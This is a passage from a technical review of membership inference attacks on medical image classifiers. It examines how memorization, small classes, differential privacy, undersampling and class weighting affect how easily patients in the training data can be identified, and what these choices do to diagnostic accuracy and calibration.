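Hamidouche and colleagues conclude that an attack can be effective only if the model overfits. Their evidence is that one attack did little better than guessing, on average, against one model that barely overfits. A stronger attack might have done better, and even a simple attack can identify a few patients when its average success is low.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines a score for how far a training procedure memorizes the diagnosis of one image. It compares many models trained with the image to many trained without it, on otherwise identical data. The score is the share of models that get the image right in the first group minus the share in the second. A score near 1 means that almost all models get the image right if they trained on it, and almost none do otherwise.

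For that one image, the score is also the membership advantage of an attacker who guesses "member" when the classifier's diagnosis is right. Feldman shows that the average score over the training images equals the expected generalization gap, apart from a negligible difference due to training with one image fewer. Yeom and colleagues' formula therefore describes an average of individual risks.

Taken at face value, ResNet18's gap of 1.26 points could arise if each of the 1,500 training images had a memorization score of 0.0126. In that case, no attacker could learn anything useful about any patient from a correct diagnosis. But the gap would be the same if the model had completely memorized 19 images and none of the others. An attacker who flagged only those 19 would never mistake a non-member for a member, but would have an overall accuracy of just 50.6%.

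Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues found records of this kind in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018). Before attacking, they looked for vulnerable images by choosing those with few close neighbours in the features a neural network extracts. They then guessed "member" if the target model was more confident about an image than models trained without it usually were, much as in the offline version of LiRA.

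Long and colleagues tested the attack on 100 models whose accuracy on training and test data differed by less than one percentage point. Their method picked 16 targets from 20,000 images of handwritten digits, and each image was in the training data of half the models. The attack identified 591 of the 800 cases in which a model had trained on one of the 16 images, and wrongly flagged 42 of the 800 cases in which the model had not. With a stricter threshold, it identified 195 cases and wrongly flagged none.

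The same study directly compares models with equal gaps between training and test accuracy. When Long and colleagues stopped training early, the models were 97% accurate on training images and 96% on test images. With longer training, the figures were 99% and 98%. The gap was one percentage point both times, but the share of cases that the attack detected rose from 6% to 74%. The comparison is imperfect because the method picked 28 vulnerable images for the shorter training and 16 for the longer.

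The results were much weaker for a medical dataset of cell measurements from breast lump samples. The method picked 5 of 200 records, and the attack detected 8 out of 250 cases (3.2%), with one false positive. The digit results therefore show that a classifier that generalizes well can still expose particular records, but the cell results give little indication of how often this happens in medicine.

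To see what vulnerable images look like, Khalil and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with strong precautions against overfitting and selected the training images that an attack on the loss could detect at a false positive rate of 1%. On a two-dimensional map of the model's internal features, most of these images lay at the edges of their categories. Examples included a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a large blue sky. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the classification often highlighted incidental details in these images, such as the net, but highlighted the animal or vehicle in typical images.

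Khalil and colleagues describe this model as not overfitted, but it was 99.85% accurate on training images and 91.78% on test images. Because of this 8-point gap, the study cannot clearly show whether overfitting is necessary for the attack to succeed. The choice of images is also uncertain because, as the previous section explained, a loss threshold flags some images just because they are easy to classify. The study does add a description of the vulnerable images that fits Long and colleagues' selection rule, since both identify images that differ from others with the same label.

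### Why an accurate model may have to memorize

Feldman argues that developers often can't remove memorization and make their models more accurate at the same time. His theory treats each class as a mixture of subtypes, a few common and many rare, and assumes that a model can't reliably classify a subtype until it has trained on an example of it. When the distribution has a long tail, meaning that rare subtypes together make up a substantial share of the data, many of them appear in the training set exactly once.

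Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 chest X-rays, and 100 of them are each the only example of their kind. One might show pneumonia in a patient who has had a lung removed. Sixty of these belong to subtypes that each occur in one patient in 10,000, and the other 40 are oddities that will practically never recur, such as an image with a freak artefact. The model misdiagnoses each subtype unless it memorizes its one example.

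Memorizing the 60 useful examples prevents errors in 60 of every 10,000 future patients, which raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The 40 oddities add nothing to accuracy. Each of the 100 images appears only once, however, and the data do not show which subtypes will return, so the model must memorize all 100 to gain the full 0.6 points. An attacker who has one of those X-rays can then tell from the model's diagnosis alone whether it was in the training set.

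Feldman's theorem gives the general cost. For examples that are alone in their subtype,

extra error ≥ τ × (number of such examples the model gets wrong)

where the extra error is relative to the best possible training procedure, and τ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once in the training data. In the example above, τ is the average over all 100 images, or 0.6 in 10,000. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then alone in their subtype. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is itself about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

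If the model can learn from other X-rays what pneumonia looks like in a patient with one lung, memorizing that patient's image is unnecessary. For memorization to help, the diagnosis must also apply to future patients of the same subtype and be more likely to be right than any alternative. Wrong labels can therefore undermine the argument for memorization. Feldman notes that memorizing a mislabelled image from a common subtype can do harm, because the other images already show the right answer. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that when errors are frequent, memorizing them may reduce accuracy.

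In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training thousands of models on random subsets of standard image collections. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. These included mislabelled pictures and outliers, as the theory predicts, but removing the whole group lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

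The theory also predicts that individual training images help the model classify particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images, 2.9% of the total, whose classification depended substantially on at least one memorized training image. Of these, 1,298 depended on only one. On CIFAR-100, removing the memorized training images that had this effect reduced accuracy on the test images that depended on them from 72% to 45% and hardly changed it on the others.

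Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collect images. The pairs with the strongest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, but most pairs had weaker effects and usually weren't from the same session. Medical collections could produce the same artefact if different X-rays of one patient are in both the training and test data. The size of the effect also depends on the images. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in MNIST, which has many similar examples of each digit, compared with 1,641 in ImageNet. Medical images could fall anywhere between these extremes, since routine chest X-rays are highly standardized while rare diseases and unusual anatomy are not.

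Direct evidence that classifiers memorize details from a single medical image is weak. In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) added the invented name "JOHN" to one chest X-ray in a training set and trained ten models, stopping each when its loss on held-out images was lowest. In six of the ten models, adding the name to other X-rays significantly raised confidence in the original X-ray's diagnosis. But the average increase was only 0.007, and a model that had never seen the name in training might also react slightly to the added letters. The experiment makes it plausible that a classifier can memorize one patient's details before it overfits, though showing that an attacker could exploit this would require a larger effect.

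### Sufficient, but for what?

A generalization gap is enough for an attack to beat guessing on average, but not enough to identify anyone with confidence. The simple attack on EfficientNet has an advantage of nearly 0.20, but it flags 77% of non-members along with 97% of members. An attacker can be sure about one patient only if that patient's image changed the model's output far more than most images do, and the gap does not show whether any image did.

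Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is not logically necessary for the attack to succeed, but their proof uses a deliberately sabotaged training procedure. For each training image, the procedure adds a scrambled image with a label generated from a secret key. To test whether an image was in the training set, an attacker who knows the key recreates its scrambled version and checks whether the model returns the generated label. This attack is nearly perfect. The model still classifies ordinary images almost as it would have without the additions, so the gap between its performance on training images and on unseen ones barely changes. The result matters in practice only if a hospital uses training software from a malicious supplier.

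For honestly trained models, Long and colleagues' experiment on digits is better evidence, and it shows a small gap between training and test accuracy. A gap of one percentage point over 10,000 training images is equivalent to 100 fully memorized images, more than enough to account for the eight or so vulnerable images in each training set. The attack can therefore succeed without overfitting in the everyday sense of a noticeable loss of accuracy on new data. It does require that training on the record changed the model's behaviour somewhere, though not always on the record itself. Long and colleagues identified one person in a census dataset by querying the model with other, artificial records. This worked in 14% of the models trained on that person's data, with no false positives, whereas querying the person's own record never worked at the same level of strictness.

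A hospital can treat a large gap between training and test performance as a warning, but even when the gap is small, it has to measure how well the attack works on individual patients. Knolle and colleagues measured this for each patient and found near-perfect attacks on some people in datasets where the average attack was close to guessing.

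## Are patients from small classes easier to identify?

Most experiments find that attackers can identify members of small classes more easily. Memorized images tend to be unlike others with the same label, and a patient whose diagnosis is rare in the training data has few similar images there. But the most striking results come from classes of about five images in a collection of everyday photographs, so they are a poor guide to most medical datasets.

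### Why one image counts for more in a small class

A very simple classifier could convert each image to a list of numerical features, average the features for each diagnosis, and assign a new image to the diagnosis with the nearest average. Adding one X-ray to a class of 2,500 moves that class's average about 1/2,500 of the way toward the X-ray. In a class of 25, it moves the average about 100 times as far. This shifts the boundary between the two diagnoses and makes the model more confident about that X-ray.

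The average also varies randomly depending on which other patients are in the training set, which makes membership harder to detect. This variation is also larger in the small class, but only by a factor of 10, because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images. The effect of membership is therefore 10 times as large relative to the random variation in the class of 25.

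In the earlier LiRA example, the curves for members and non-members were 2 standard deviations apart. If that X-ray belonged to a class 100 times as large, they would be only 0.2 standard deviations apart. The AUC of the attack would fall from 0.92 to 0.56, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attack would find 0.2% of members instead of 14%.

Neural networks are more complicated because they learn many features from all classes together. But *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) derives a similar relationship for the attacks LiRA and RMIA, whose success falls as a power of the number of examples per class. Its experiments on image classifiers adapted from a pre-trained network show the same pattern.

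Small classes also tend to have a wider generalization gap. *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (2022) describes a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. The network classified its training images almost perfectly but had difficulty with unseen images from the small classes. Yeom and colleagues' formula applies within each class, so a model that correctly diagnoses every training image of a rare disease but only 40% of unseen ones gives an attacker a membership advantage of at least 0.60 for those patients. The model's generalization gap across all classes could still be only a few percentage points.

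An image can stand out for reasons other than class size. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that long-tailed data is defined by atypicality rather than low frequency as such. The vulnerable images that Khalil and colleagues found were outliers in classes of equal size. A rare disease that looks much the same in every patient could therefore expose its patients less than its rarity suggests.

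### A separate threshold for each diagnosis

Differences in class size can also make a model more confident about some diagnoses than others, which is a problem for an attacker who uses a single confidence threshold. Suppose a classifier typically gives normal X-rays a confidence of 0.99 if it trained on them and 0.97 if it did not, and gives pneumonia X-rays 0.90 and 0.60. An attacker who flags everything above 0.98 finds the normal members but misses the pneumonia members. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 catches the pneumonia members but also flags normal X-rays the model did not train on. With separate thresholds of 0.98 for normal X-rays and 0.75 for pneumonia, the attacker gets all four cases right.

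In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) used a shadow model to set a separate threshold for each class, choosing the value that best separated the shadow model's training data from other data. They tested this on a model that predicts which of 100 procedures was the main one in a hospital stay in Texas. The attack's accuracy rose from 64.7% with a single threshold to 67.8% with one for each procedure. The gain ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points across three scores and three versions of the model, two of which were trained in ways that reduce leakage.

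Class thresholds mainly help simple attacks, since LiRA already fits its curves to each image separately. They also require examples of every class. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) considers attackers who have no examples from some classes, which could easily happen with a rare disease.

Shokri and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained shadow models on artificial purchase records. For a few classes, fewer than 10% of the records that the attack flagged as members were members. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the target model's training data, and the search used to generate artificial records could hardly produce realistic examples of them. Therefore, even if people in rare classes are easier to identify with good data, they can be harder to identify when the attacker's data is poor.

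### Early evidence

Shokri and colleagues found that, with shadow models trained on real data, the attack was generally less precise for classes with more training data. It was more precise for classes with a wider generalization gap.

Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, changed the size of only one class in CIFAR-10. They increased automobiles in steps from 1% of the training data to 10%, their share when all ten classes are equal. With equal classes, the attack was less accurate for automobiles than for the average image. When automobiles made up 5% of the data or less, it was more accurate for them, and the difference grew as the class shrank. Because the images were of the same kind throughout, this reversal is good evidence that class size itself affects the attack's accuracy.

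Truex and colleagues also attacked decision trees that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Fewer than a quarter of the people in the data do. As the trees grew deeper and overfitted more, the high earners became more exposed than the average person. Their explanation is that members of a small class have fewer others to hide among.

In *Data and Model Dependencies of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Tonni, Vatsalan and colleagues studied only two-class problems, using purchase, hospital and census records. They ran 100 experiments at each level of class balance. The lowest attack accuracy at each level fell from about 70% when the classes were most uneven to about 50% when they were equal. But members made up 75% of the records in every experiment, so if the tests kept that proportion, always guessing "member" would have been right 75% of the time. The results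 also combine the two classes, so they do not show whether the smaller one was more exposed.

### When the average hides the small classes

Lange, Heykeroth and Rahm (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, ran more systematic tests on four datasets with ten classes each: MNIST, CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing and photographs of house numbers. They trained a small neural network on each and attacked it with the offline version of LiRA, using 32 shadow models.

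In the imbalance experiment, Lange and colleagues started with 5,000 images in every class and then shrank the classes in even steps. At the most extreme setting, the largest class still had 5,000 images and the smallest had 500. The share of members that the attack found rose sharply in the small classes, but the curve averaged over all classes barely changed.

The effect barely shows in the average because small classes contribute so few images. In the most extreme setting, the smallest class supplies 500 of the 27,500 training images, or 1.8%. If the attack found 40% of that class's members instead of 20%, the overall true positive rate would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. A hospital that measures only the average could easily miss the change.

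Lange and colleagues measured per-class results at a lenient false positive rate of 10%. An attacker who wrongly flags one in ten non-members cannot be confident about any individual patient. The experiment therefore shows that small classes leak more, but not that an attacker could reliably identify their members.

Lange and colleagues repeated the experiment with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. The limit is set by a parameter called epsilon, with smaller values being stricter. At an epsilon of 30, patients from small classes were still easier to identify, but the difference was much smaller. At an epsilon of 1, there was no difference. Stricter limits also made class imbalance more harmful to diagnostic performance, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share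 of its positive predictions that are right. Imbalance lowered the score by 4% without differential privacy, 8% at an epsilon of 30 and 14% at an epsilon of 1.

### Why shrinking every class had the opposite effect

In a separate experiment, Lange and colleagues kept the ten classes equal and shrank them from 5,000 images each to 50. Without differential privacy, the attack became less successful overall as the classes shrank, and its success fell by about half once each class had 1,000 images or fewer. In their discussion, however, they write that vulnerability first rose, as the models began to overfit, and then fell. In their practical advice, they also say that having fewer images per class increases vulnerability.

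The F1 scores help to explain the fall, because a model that has learned little from its training images can leak little about them. The scores averaged 0.89 with 5,000 images per class but only 0.19 with 100, which is not far above guessing among ten classes.

The training schedule probably contributed. Every model went through its training data 30 times in batches of 256 images, which gives about 5,900 parameter updates with 50,000 images but only about 120 with 1,000. The models with the smallest classes were barely trained, as well as short of data. In the imbalance experiment, the large classes kept the number of updates in the thousands, so the network had enough updates to learn the images in the small classes too.

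The fall in attack success therefore does not mean patients in small classes are safe. The situation of a rare disease in a large dataset is more like the one in the imbalance experiment, because the developer will train the model until it works well on the common diagnoses.

### Classes with only a few images

Hu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in the Long Tail*, tested much greater imbalance. They gave the largest class in CIFAR-10 2,500 training images and made each subsequent class smaller by a constant factor. They trained the networks for 200 passes through the data and attacked them using LiRA with 63 shadow models. The table shows the share of members the attack found at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over ten target models. The class sizes are derived from the paper's description.

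| Class ratio | Images in the smallest class | Members found in the largest class | Members found in the smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | roughly 500 to 700 | 17.1% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 50 | 2.2% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 25 | 0.5% | 29.7% |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 100% |

At a ratio of 500, the model correctly classified only 3.5% of unseen images from the smallest class. If it classified the five training images from that class correctly, an attacker could have separated members from non-members almost perfectly by labeling every correctly classified image a member.

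The risk in the largest class falls partly because the class grows. The balanced dataset had about as many images in total as the unbalanced ones, so each of its classes had only a few hundred. As the ratio increased, the largest class grew to 2,500 images and the smallest shrank. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of images.

The figures for the smallest class are also erratic. They fall by half between ratios of 50 and 100, then rise to 100%. The figure of 1.89% for a ratio of 200 may be a misprint, because the paper presents it as an example of high risk.

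Such small classes make it impossible to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. Hu and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so a class with 25 training images would have had about 25 non-members. A single false positive is then 4%, and every limit below that allows none, so the attack's result must be the same at all of them. For that class, the attack found 45% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, and 30% at every limit from 2% down to 0.1%. Because the number of non-members explains this lack of change, it does not support Hu and colleagues' interpretation that small classes remain exposed even when the attacker can make very few mistakes.

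With five members and five non-members, an attack that assigned random scores would find 17% of the members, on average, with no false positives, because each member has a one in six chance of scoring higher than all five non-members. The reported 100% is far above that, so members of the smallest class were easy to distinguish from the non-members in the test. But five non-members are too few to show that an attacker would misidentify only one non-member in a thousand as a member.

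A medium-sized class gives a more reliable estimate. At a ratio of 500, the fifth-largest class had about 160 training images, and the attack found 27% of its members. Random scores would find less than 1%. At a ratio of 50, the same class had about 440 images, and the attack found 9%.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in a text classifier. They also found that the attacker does not need to know the class ratio. When they trained the shadow models on classes of equal size, the attack became much weaker for the largest classes but only slightly weaker for the smallest.

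### Better accuracy does not remove the risk

Given the 3.5% accuracy, one possible remedy is to make the model better at recognizing the small classes. Hu and colleagues tried this with a large image model that other researchers had trained on a broad collection of pictures. They used six methods to adapt it to the dataset with a class ratio of 500.

Accuracy rose to about 90% or more in every class. The share of members found in the largest class fell to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing at that false positive rate. In the smallest class, the share was 80% in Hu and colleagues' main example and no lower than 54% with any method, well above the 17% that random scores would produce. The model now classified most unseen images correctly, so the attacker would have learned little from checking whether its answers were correct, and LiRA must have been detecting differences in confidence.

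They also trained networks from scratch with six loss functions designed for unbalanced data, including one that counts errors on small classes more heavily. One of the six raised accuracy on the smallest class from about 3% to 43%, but the attack still found nearly all of its members. Class weighting of this kind may therefore improve the diagnosis of a rare disease without making its patients harder to identify.

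To find out why, Hu and colleagues estimated how much each training image contributed to correct classification. In the small classes of the unbalanced dataset, images that contributed more tended to have higher membership scores. The correlation was weaker in the large classes and in the balanced dataset. This agrees with Feldman's argument that a model has to rely heavily on individual images when it has few examples to learn from.

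### What differential privacy changed

Hu and colleagues also trained a network from scratch with differential privacy, at an epsilon of about 3. This method limits each image's effect on every update and adds random noise. At a ratio of 500, the share of members found fell from 1.00% to 0.13% in the largest class and from 100% to 12.62% in the smallest. Hu and colleagues conclude that small classes remain about 100 times as exposed as large ones.

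The small number of test images undermines this conclusion. An attack that assigned random scores would identify about 17% of members in a class with five non-members, so 12.62% is not evidence of a remaining leak. In the largest class, with about 2,500 non-members, the same attack would identify about 0.1%. Most of the hundredfold difference could therefore come from the class sizes in the test set.

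The definition of differential privacy also casts doubt on the figure. If two training sets differ only in whether they include one image, the definition implies that, for any attack on that image,

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

where ε is epsilon and δ is a small allowance for failure, here 0.00001. The exact epsilon was 2.79, so the attack should find at most about 1.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The reported 12.62% is almost eight times that limit. The likeliest explanation is that the real false positive rate was much higher than 0.1%.

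The loss of accuracy is clearer. The network trained from scratch remained more than 90% accurate on the largest class but fell to about 0% on most of the others. Feldman proves that some loss is unavoidable with long-tailed data, because a procedure that limits each image's influence cannot learn much from the only example of a subtype. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) likewise finds that differential privacy reliably lowers membership inference risk but can severely reduce performance for underrepresented groups.

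Starting from the pre-trained image model avoided most of this loss. With differential privacy at a similar epsilon, accuracy on the smallest class was 93%, and the attack found about 25% of its members. That is somewhat above the 17% expected from random scores, but with so few images the difference could be chance. The result may not carry over to rare diseases, because a model pre-trained on a broad collection of pictures learns far less about a disease that hardly appears in them than about everyday objects.

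### From ten kinds of object to two diagnoses

Many medical classifiers distinguish only two classes, such as pneumonia and normal. One image still has more influence in a small class, however many other classes there are. Truex and colleagues found the smaller of two classes more exposed, though they used decision trees trained on census data rather than images.

The effect is unlikely to be as large in the earlier example of 9,000 normal X-rays and 1,000 with pneumonia. The pneumonia class has 200 times as many images as the smallest class in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Hu and colleagues define a large class as one with at least 100 images, so they would count it as large. Their most alarming results are more relevant to a classifier that covers many conditions, a few of which have only a handful of cases.

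Having fewer classes also seems to reduce the risk. When Lange and colleagues cut the number of classes from ten to three, the models became more accurate and the attack less successful. Shokri and colleagues found that 93.5% of the people their attack flagged were members when the model sorted shoppers into 100 classes, but only 50.5% with two classes. A simple explanation is that the two-class model was almost as accurate on unseen data (98.4%) as on training data (99.9%). Flagging every correctly classified shopper would have given 50.4%, close to the reported 50.5%. Shokri and colleagues suggest instead that a two-class model gives the attacker too little information, because one probability determines the other, but that can't be a general barrier, since LiRA needs only one probability.

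Direct evidence from medical images is sparse. Lange and colleagues attacked one model that distinguishes COVID-19 from normal chest X-rays, trained on about 7,200 images with 1.5 normal X-rays for every COVID-19 case. The attack AUC was 0.64, but they did not report results for each class. The differences that Hamidouche and colleagues found between retinopathy grades may not be due to class size alone.

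If small classes leak more in a two-class medical model, patients with the disease will usually be at greater risk. But an attacker who uses a pneumonia-specific threshold, or LiRA with the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis, must already know or assume that the patient has pneumonia, so the attacker learns little new about the diagnosis from a successful attack.

None of these image experiments changed the size of the larger class while keeping the smaller one the same, so they do not show whether discarding normal X-rays would make the pneumonia patients harder or easier to identify.

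## What does undersampling the larger class do to accuracy and attack risk?

Undersampling protects the patients whose images it discards, but it probably makes the remaining patients in the larger class easier to identify. For patients in the smaller class, the risk can rise or fall depending on how well the model fitted their images before undersampling. Undersampling also usually makes the model find more cases of the disease, raise more false alarms and overstate each patient's probability of being ill.

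The examples below again start from 9,000 normal chest X-rays and 1,000 that show pneumonia, and undersampling keeps 1,000 of each.

### Patients whose images are discarded

An X-ray that the developer removes before training cannot influence the model, so the patient is a non-member. An attack may still mistakenly flag the patient as a member, but no more often than it flags other normal patients the model has never seen.

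The discarded images lose this protection if they go into another model that the hospital releases. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) discusses bagging, a common remedy for imbalance in which several models train on different random samples and vote on the diagnosis. If nine models each draw 1,000 of the 9,000 normal X-rays, about 65% of the normal patients end up in the training data of at least one. A single model also trains on more of the normal patients if the developer draws a fresh sample of normal X-rays for every pass through the data.

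Random undersampling also makes it harder to tell whether someone was in the hospital's original collection, because even a perfect attack on the model can find only the patients who were kept. Differential privacy expresses this as a smaller epsilon. If training has a guarantee of ε and uses a random fraction q of the normal X-rays, the guarantee for a normal patient's presence in the collection is

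ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and q = 1/9, ε′ is about 0.17. The pneumonia patients get no such benefit, since all of them stay.

The calculation assumes that the images are chosen at random. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that sampling rules that depend on the data can weaken the guarantee instead. Two studies examine methods that shrink a training set by selecting records. *Data Lineage Inference* (2024) finds privacy risks for data used before training, which ordinary attacks on the model miss, and *CoLA* (2026) describes the selection process as a separate way for information to leak. A random choice should reveal much less, because it does not depend on what the images show.

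### Patients who remain from the larger class

The normal patients who stay belong to a class of 1,000 instead of 9,000, so each of their X-rays has more influence on what the model learns about normal lungs. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, by Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, gives the best available estimate of how much this matters. They took an image model pre-trained on a large general collection, trained only its last layer on new datasets, and attacked it using LiRA with 256 shadow models. They then fitted this relation:

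log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = β_S × log₁₀(S) + β_C × log₁₀(C) + β₀

Here S is the number of training images per class, C is the number of classes, and the three coefficients are fitted separately for each false positive rate. At the higher false positive rates, β_S is about −0.5, which matches the value derived from a simplified model in the study. The attack's advantage over guessing is then proportional to 1/√S, so it is three times as large for a class with one-ninth as many images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the relation accounts for 93% of the variation in the results it was fitted to.

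Tobaben and colleagues also use the relation to calculate how many images per class would bring the average risk down to the limit that differential privacy sets. With two classes, matching an epsilon of 1 at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes about 19,000 images per class. Their figures for different epsilons imply that the attack would find roughly 0.4% of members with 9,000 images per class and 1.2% with 1,000. If these rates held for the normal class alone, the attack would identify about 34 of the 9,000 normal patients before undersampling and about 12 of the 1,000 kept afterwards. Undersampling would expose fewer normal patients in total but about triple the risk for each one kept.

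The risk to the most exposed patients depends less on class size. On Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue with and without cancer, the maximum risk to any single image fell with class size at a slope of only −0.27. Cutting the class to a ninth of its size would therefore multiply that risk by 1.8 instead of 3. But collecting more data also does little to protect these patients. Matching an epsilon of 1 for the most exposed record would take about 7 million images per class, even at a false positive rate of 10%.

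These estimates come from datasets with the same number of images in every class, so they cannot show exactly what happens when only one class shrinks. They may also be too low for models trained from scratch, since the relation underestimated the risk for those that Carlini and colleagues attacked. That is possibly because the models had to learn all their parameters from the sensitive data, or because the attack also used altered copies of each image. However, a model that learns too little from a small dataset may leak less, as Lange and colleagues found when they shrank every class.

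*Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing training on a full dataset with training on 20,000 images selected from it. Some images that were very safe in the full dataset leaked much more when they were part of the smaller set. Selecting images that the model easily forgets during training gave better accuracy than selecting at random, but much higher leakage. This method kept 74% of the deliberately mislabelled images that the study used to measure leakage, compared with about 40% for random selection. A hospital that keeps the "most informative" normal X-rays may therefore be keeping those of the patients who are easiest to identify.

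In an older experiment, *Statistical Privacy Guarantees of Machine Learning Preprocessing Techniques*, Lau and Passerat-Palmbach (2021) varied the amount of undersampling. They trained linear regressions with differential privacy on a small table of computer specifications, treating the top 10% of outcomes as the minority. They estimated leakage (epsilon) from how much a few predictions changed when they left records out. Undersampling barely changed the estimate except when training added almost no noise, where it increased leakage. They attribute this to the extra noise a smaller dataset needs for the same guarantee, which offset the added leakage at the stricter settings. Training an ordinary classifier adds no such noise, so the result with almost no noise is the relevant one, although a linear regression is very different from an X-ray model.

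### Patients with the disease

Undersampling leaves the number of pneumonia X-rays unchanged but raises their share of the training data from 10% to 50%. Classifying them correctly therefore reduces the average training loss much more. Whether this helps an attacker depends on how the model performed on these patients' X-rays before undersampling.

Suppose a small network trained on all the data mostly answers "normal". It recognises 70% of the pneumonia X-rays it trained on and 65% of unseen ones. After undersampling, it recognises 95% and 85%. The generalization gap for pneumonia grows from 5 to 10 points, which doubles the membership advantage of an attacker who only checks whether the diagnosis is right. A larger network might recognise all of its pneumonia training images before undersampling, but only 60% of unseen ones. If undersampling raises that 60% to 80%, the gap falls from 40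 points to 20 and the same attack loses half its advantage.

Undersampling the normal class can also make pneumonia patients harder to identify. The simple classifier from the previous section compares an image with the average for each diagnosis. An average of 1,000 normal X-rays varies more between random samples than an average of 9,000, so the boundary between the diagnoses also varies more, which obscures the effect of any single pneumonia X-ray. If X-rays vary equally within both classes, the distance between the member and non-member curves, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by about 25%.

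The training schedule can have the opposite effect. Undersampling reduces the dataset from 10,000 images to 2,000, so the same number of passes gives only a fifth as many parameter updates. A developer who makes up the difference with more passes shows the model each pneumonia X-ray five times as often, which gives it more chances to memorize the image. There is therefore no general rule for whether undersampling protects patients with the disease. To find out, a developer has to attack the models trained with and without undersampling and compare the results for each diagnosis.

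### Accuracy, sensitivity and F1

As the first section showed, a model that always answers "normal" is 90% accurate on this collection, because overall accuracy counts every image equally.

Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the model finds, ignores the healthy patients. It therefore exposes a model that always answers "normal", but a model that always answers "pneumonia" has a perfect score. The F1 score penalizes both mistakes:

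F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pneumonia cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed. Correctly classified normal X-rays do not appear in the formula, so a large number of them cannot inflate the score. The table shows invented results on 900 normal X-rays and 100 with pneumonia.

| Model | Pneumonia cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | F1 |
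|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "normal" | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Trained on all images | 60 | 10 | 95.0% | 60% | 0.71 |
| Trained after undersampling | 85 | 90 | 89.5% | 85% | 0.62 |

The undersampled model finds 85 of the 100 cases but is less accurate than the useless one. Its F1 score is also lower than that of the model trained on all images, because more than half of its alarms are false. If a radiologist looks at every flagged X-ray, 80 extra false alarms may be acceptable for finding 25 more cases.

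F1 depends on how common the disease is in the test data, so it is misleading if the developer undersamples the test set too. With 100 X-rays of each kind and the same error rates, the undersampled model would have an F1 of 0.87 and the other model 0.74, which reverses their ranking. A hospital should ask for results on a test set with the usual proportion of sick patients.

### Probabilities that are too high

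Undersampling also makes the model overestimate the chance of pneumonia. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has the disease equal the odds before seeing the X-ray multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. The starting odds are 1 to 9 in the original collection and 1 to 1 after undersampling, so the model's odds are nine times too high. A predicted chance of 50% should be about 10%, and a predicted chance of 90% should be about 50%.

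A developer can correct this without retraining. If the model reports a probability q and undersampling reduced the class ratio by a factor of k, the corrected probability is

q / (q + k × (1 − q))

This assumes that the developer discarded images at random, that the model's probabilities were accurate for the undersampled data, and that pneumonia is as common in the clinic as in the original collection.

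Lowering the decision threshold is a simpler alternative to undersampling. By the same calculation, flagging X-rays scored above 50% by the undersampled model is roughly equivalent to flagging those scored above 10% by a model trained on all the data. A hospital that only wants higher sensitivity can therefore lower the threshold and keep all its data. This does not change the model's probabilities, so it makes no difference to an attacker who can see them. Correcting the undersampled model's probabilities does not protect patients either, because an attacker who knows k can reverse the formula.

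### Class weighting

Class weighting here counts each error on a pneumonia X-ray nine times. This shifts the model's probabilities in the same way as undersampling, but every patient with a normal X-ray remains a member of the training set.

da Silva, Batista-Jr and colleagues (2025), in *Data-level sampling for dealing with imbalanced datasets*, compared the privacy risks of the two methods. One of their datasets was census data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with 39,780 people in the larger class and 7,841 in the smaller, a ratio of 5.07. The other was for predicting scientists' future publications, with 23,168 and 5,313 people, a ratio of 4.36. They trained nine small neural networks on each dataset with undersampling and nine with a class weight of 4.5. Class weighting gave the attacker a membership advantage of up to 0.3 and generally leaked more than undersampling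 on the census data. On the publication data the attack worked poorly, and the two methods differed little.

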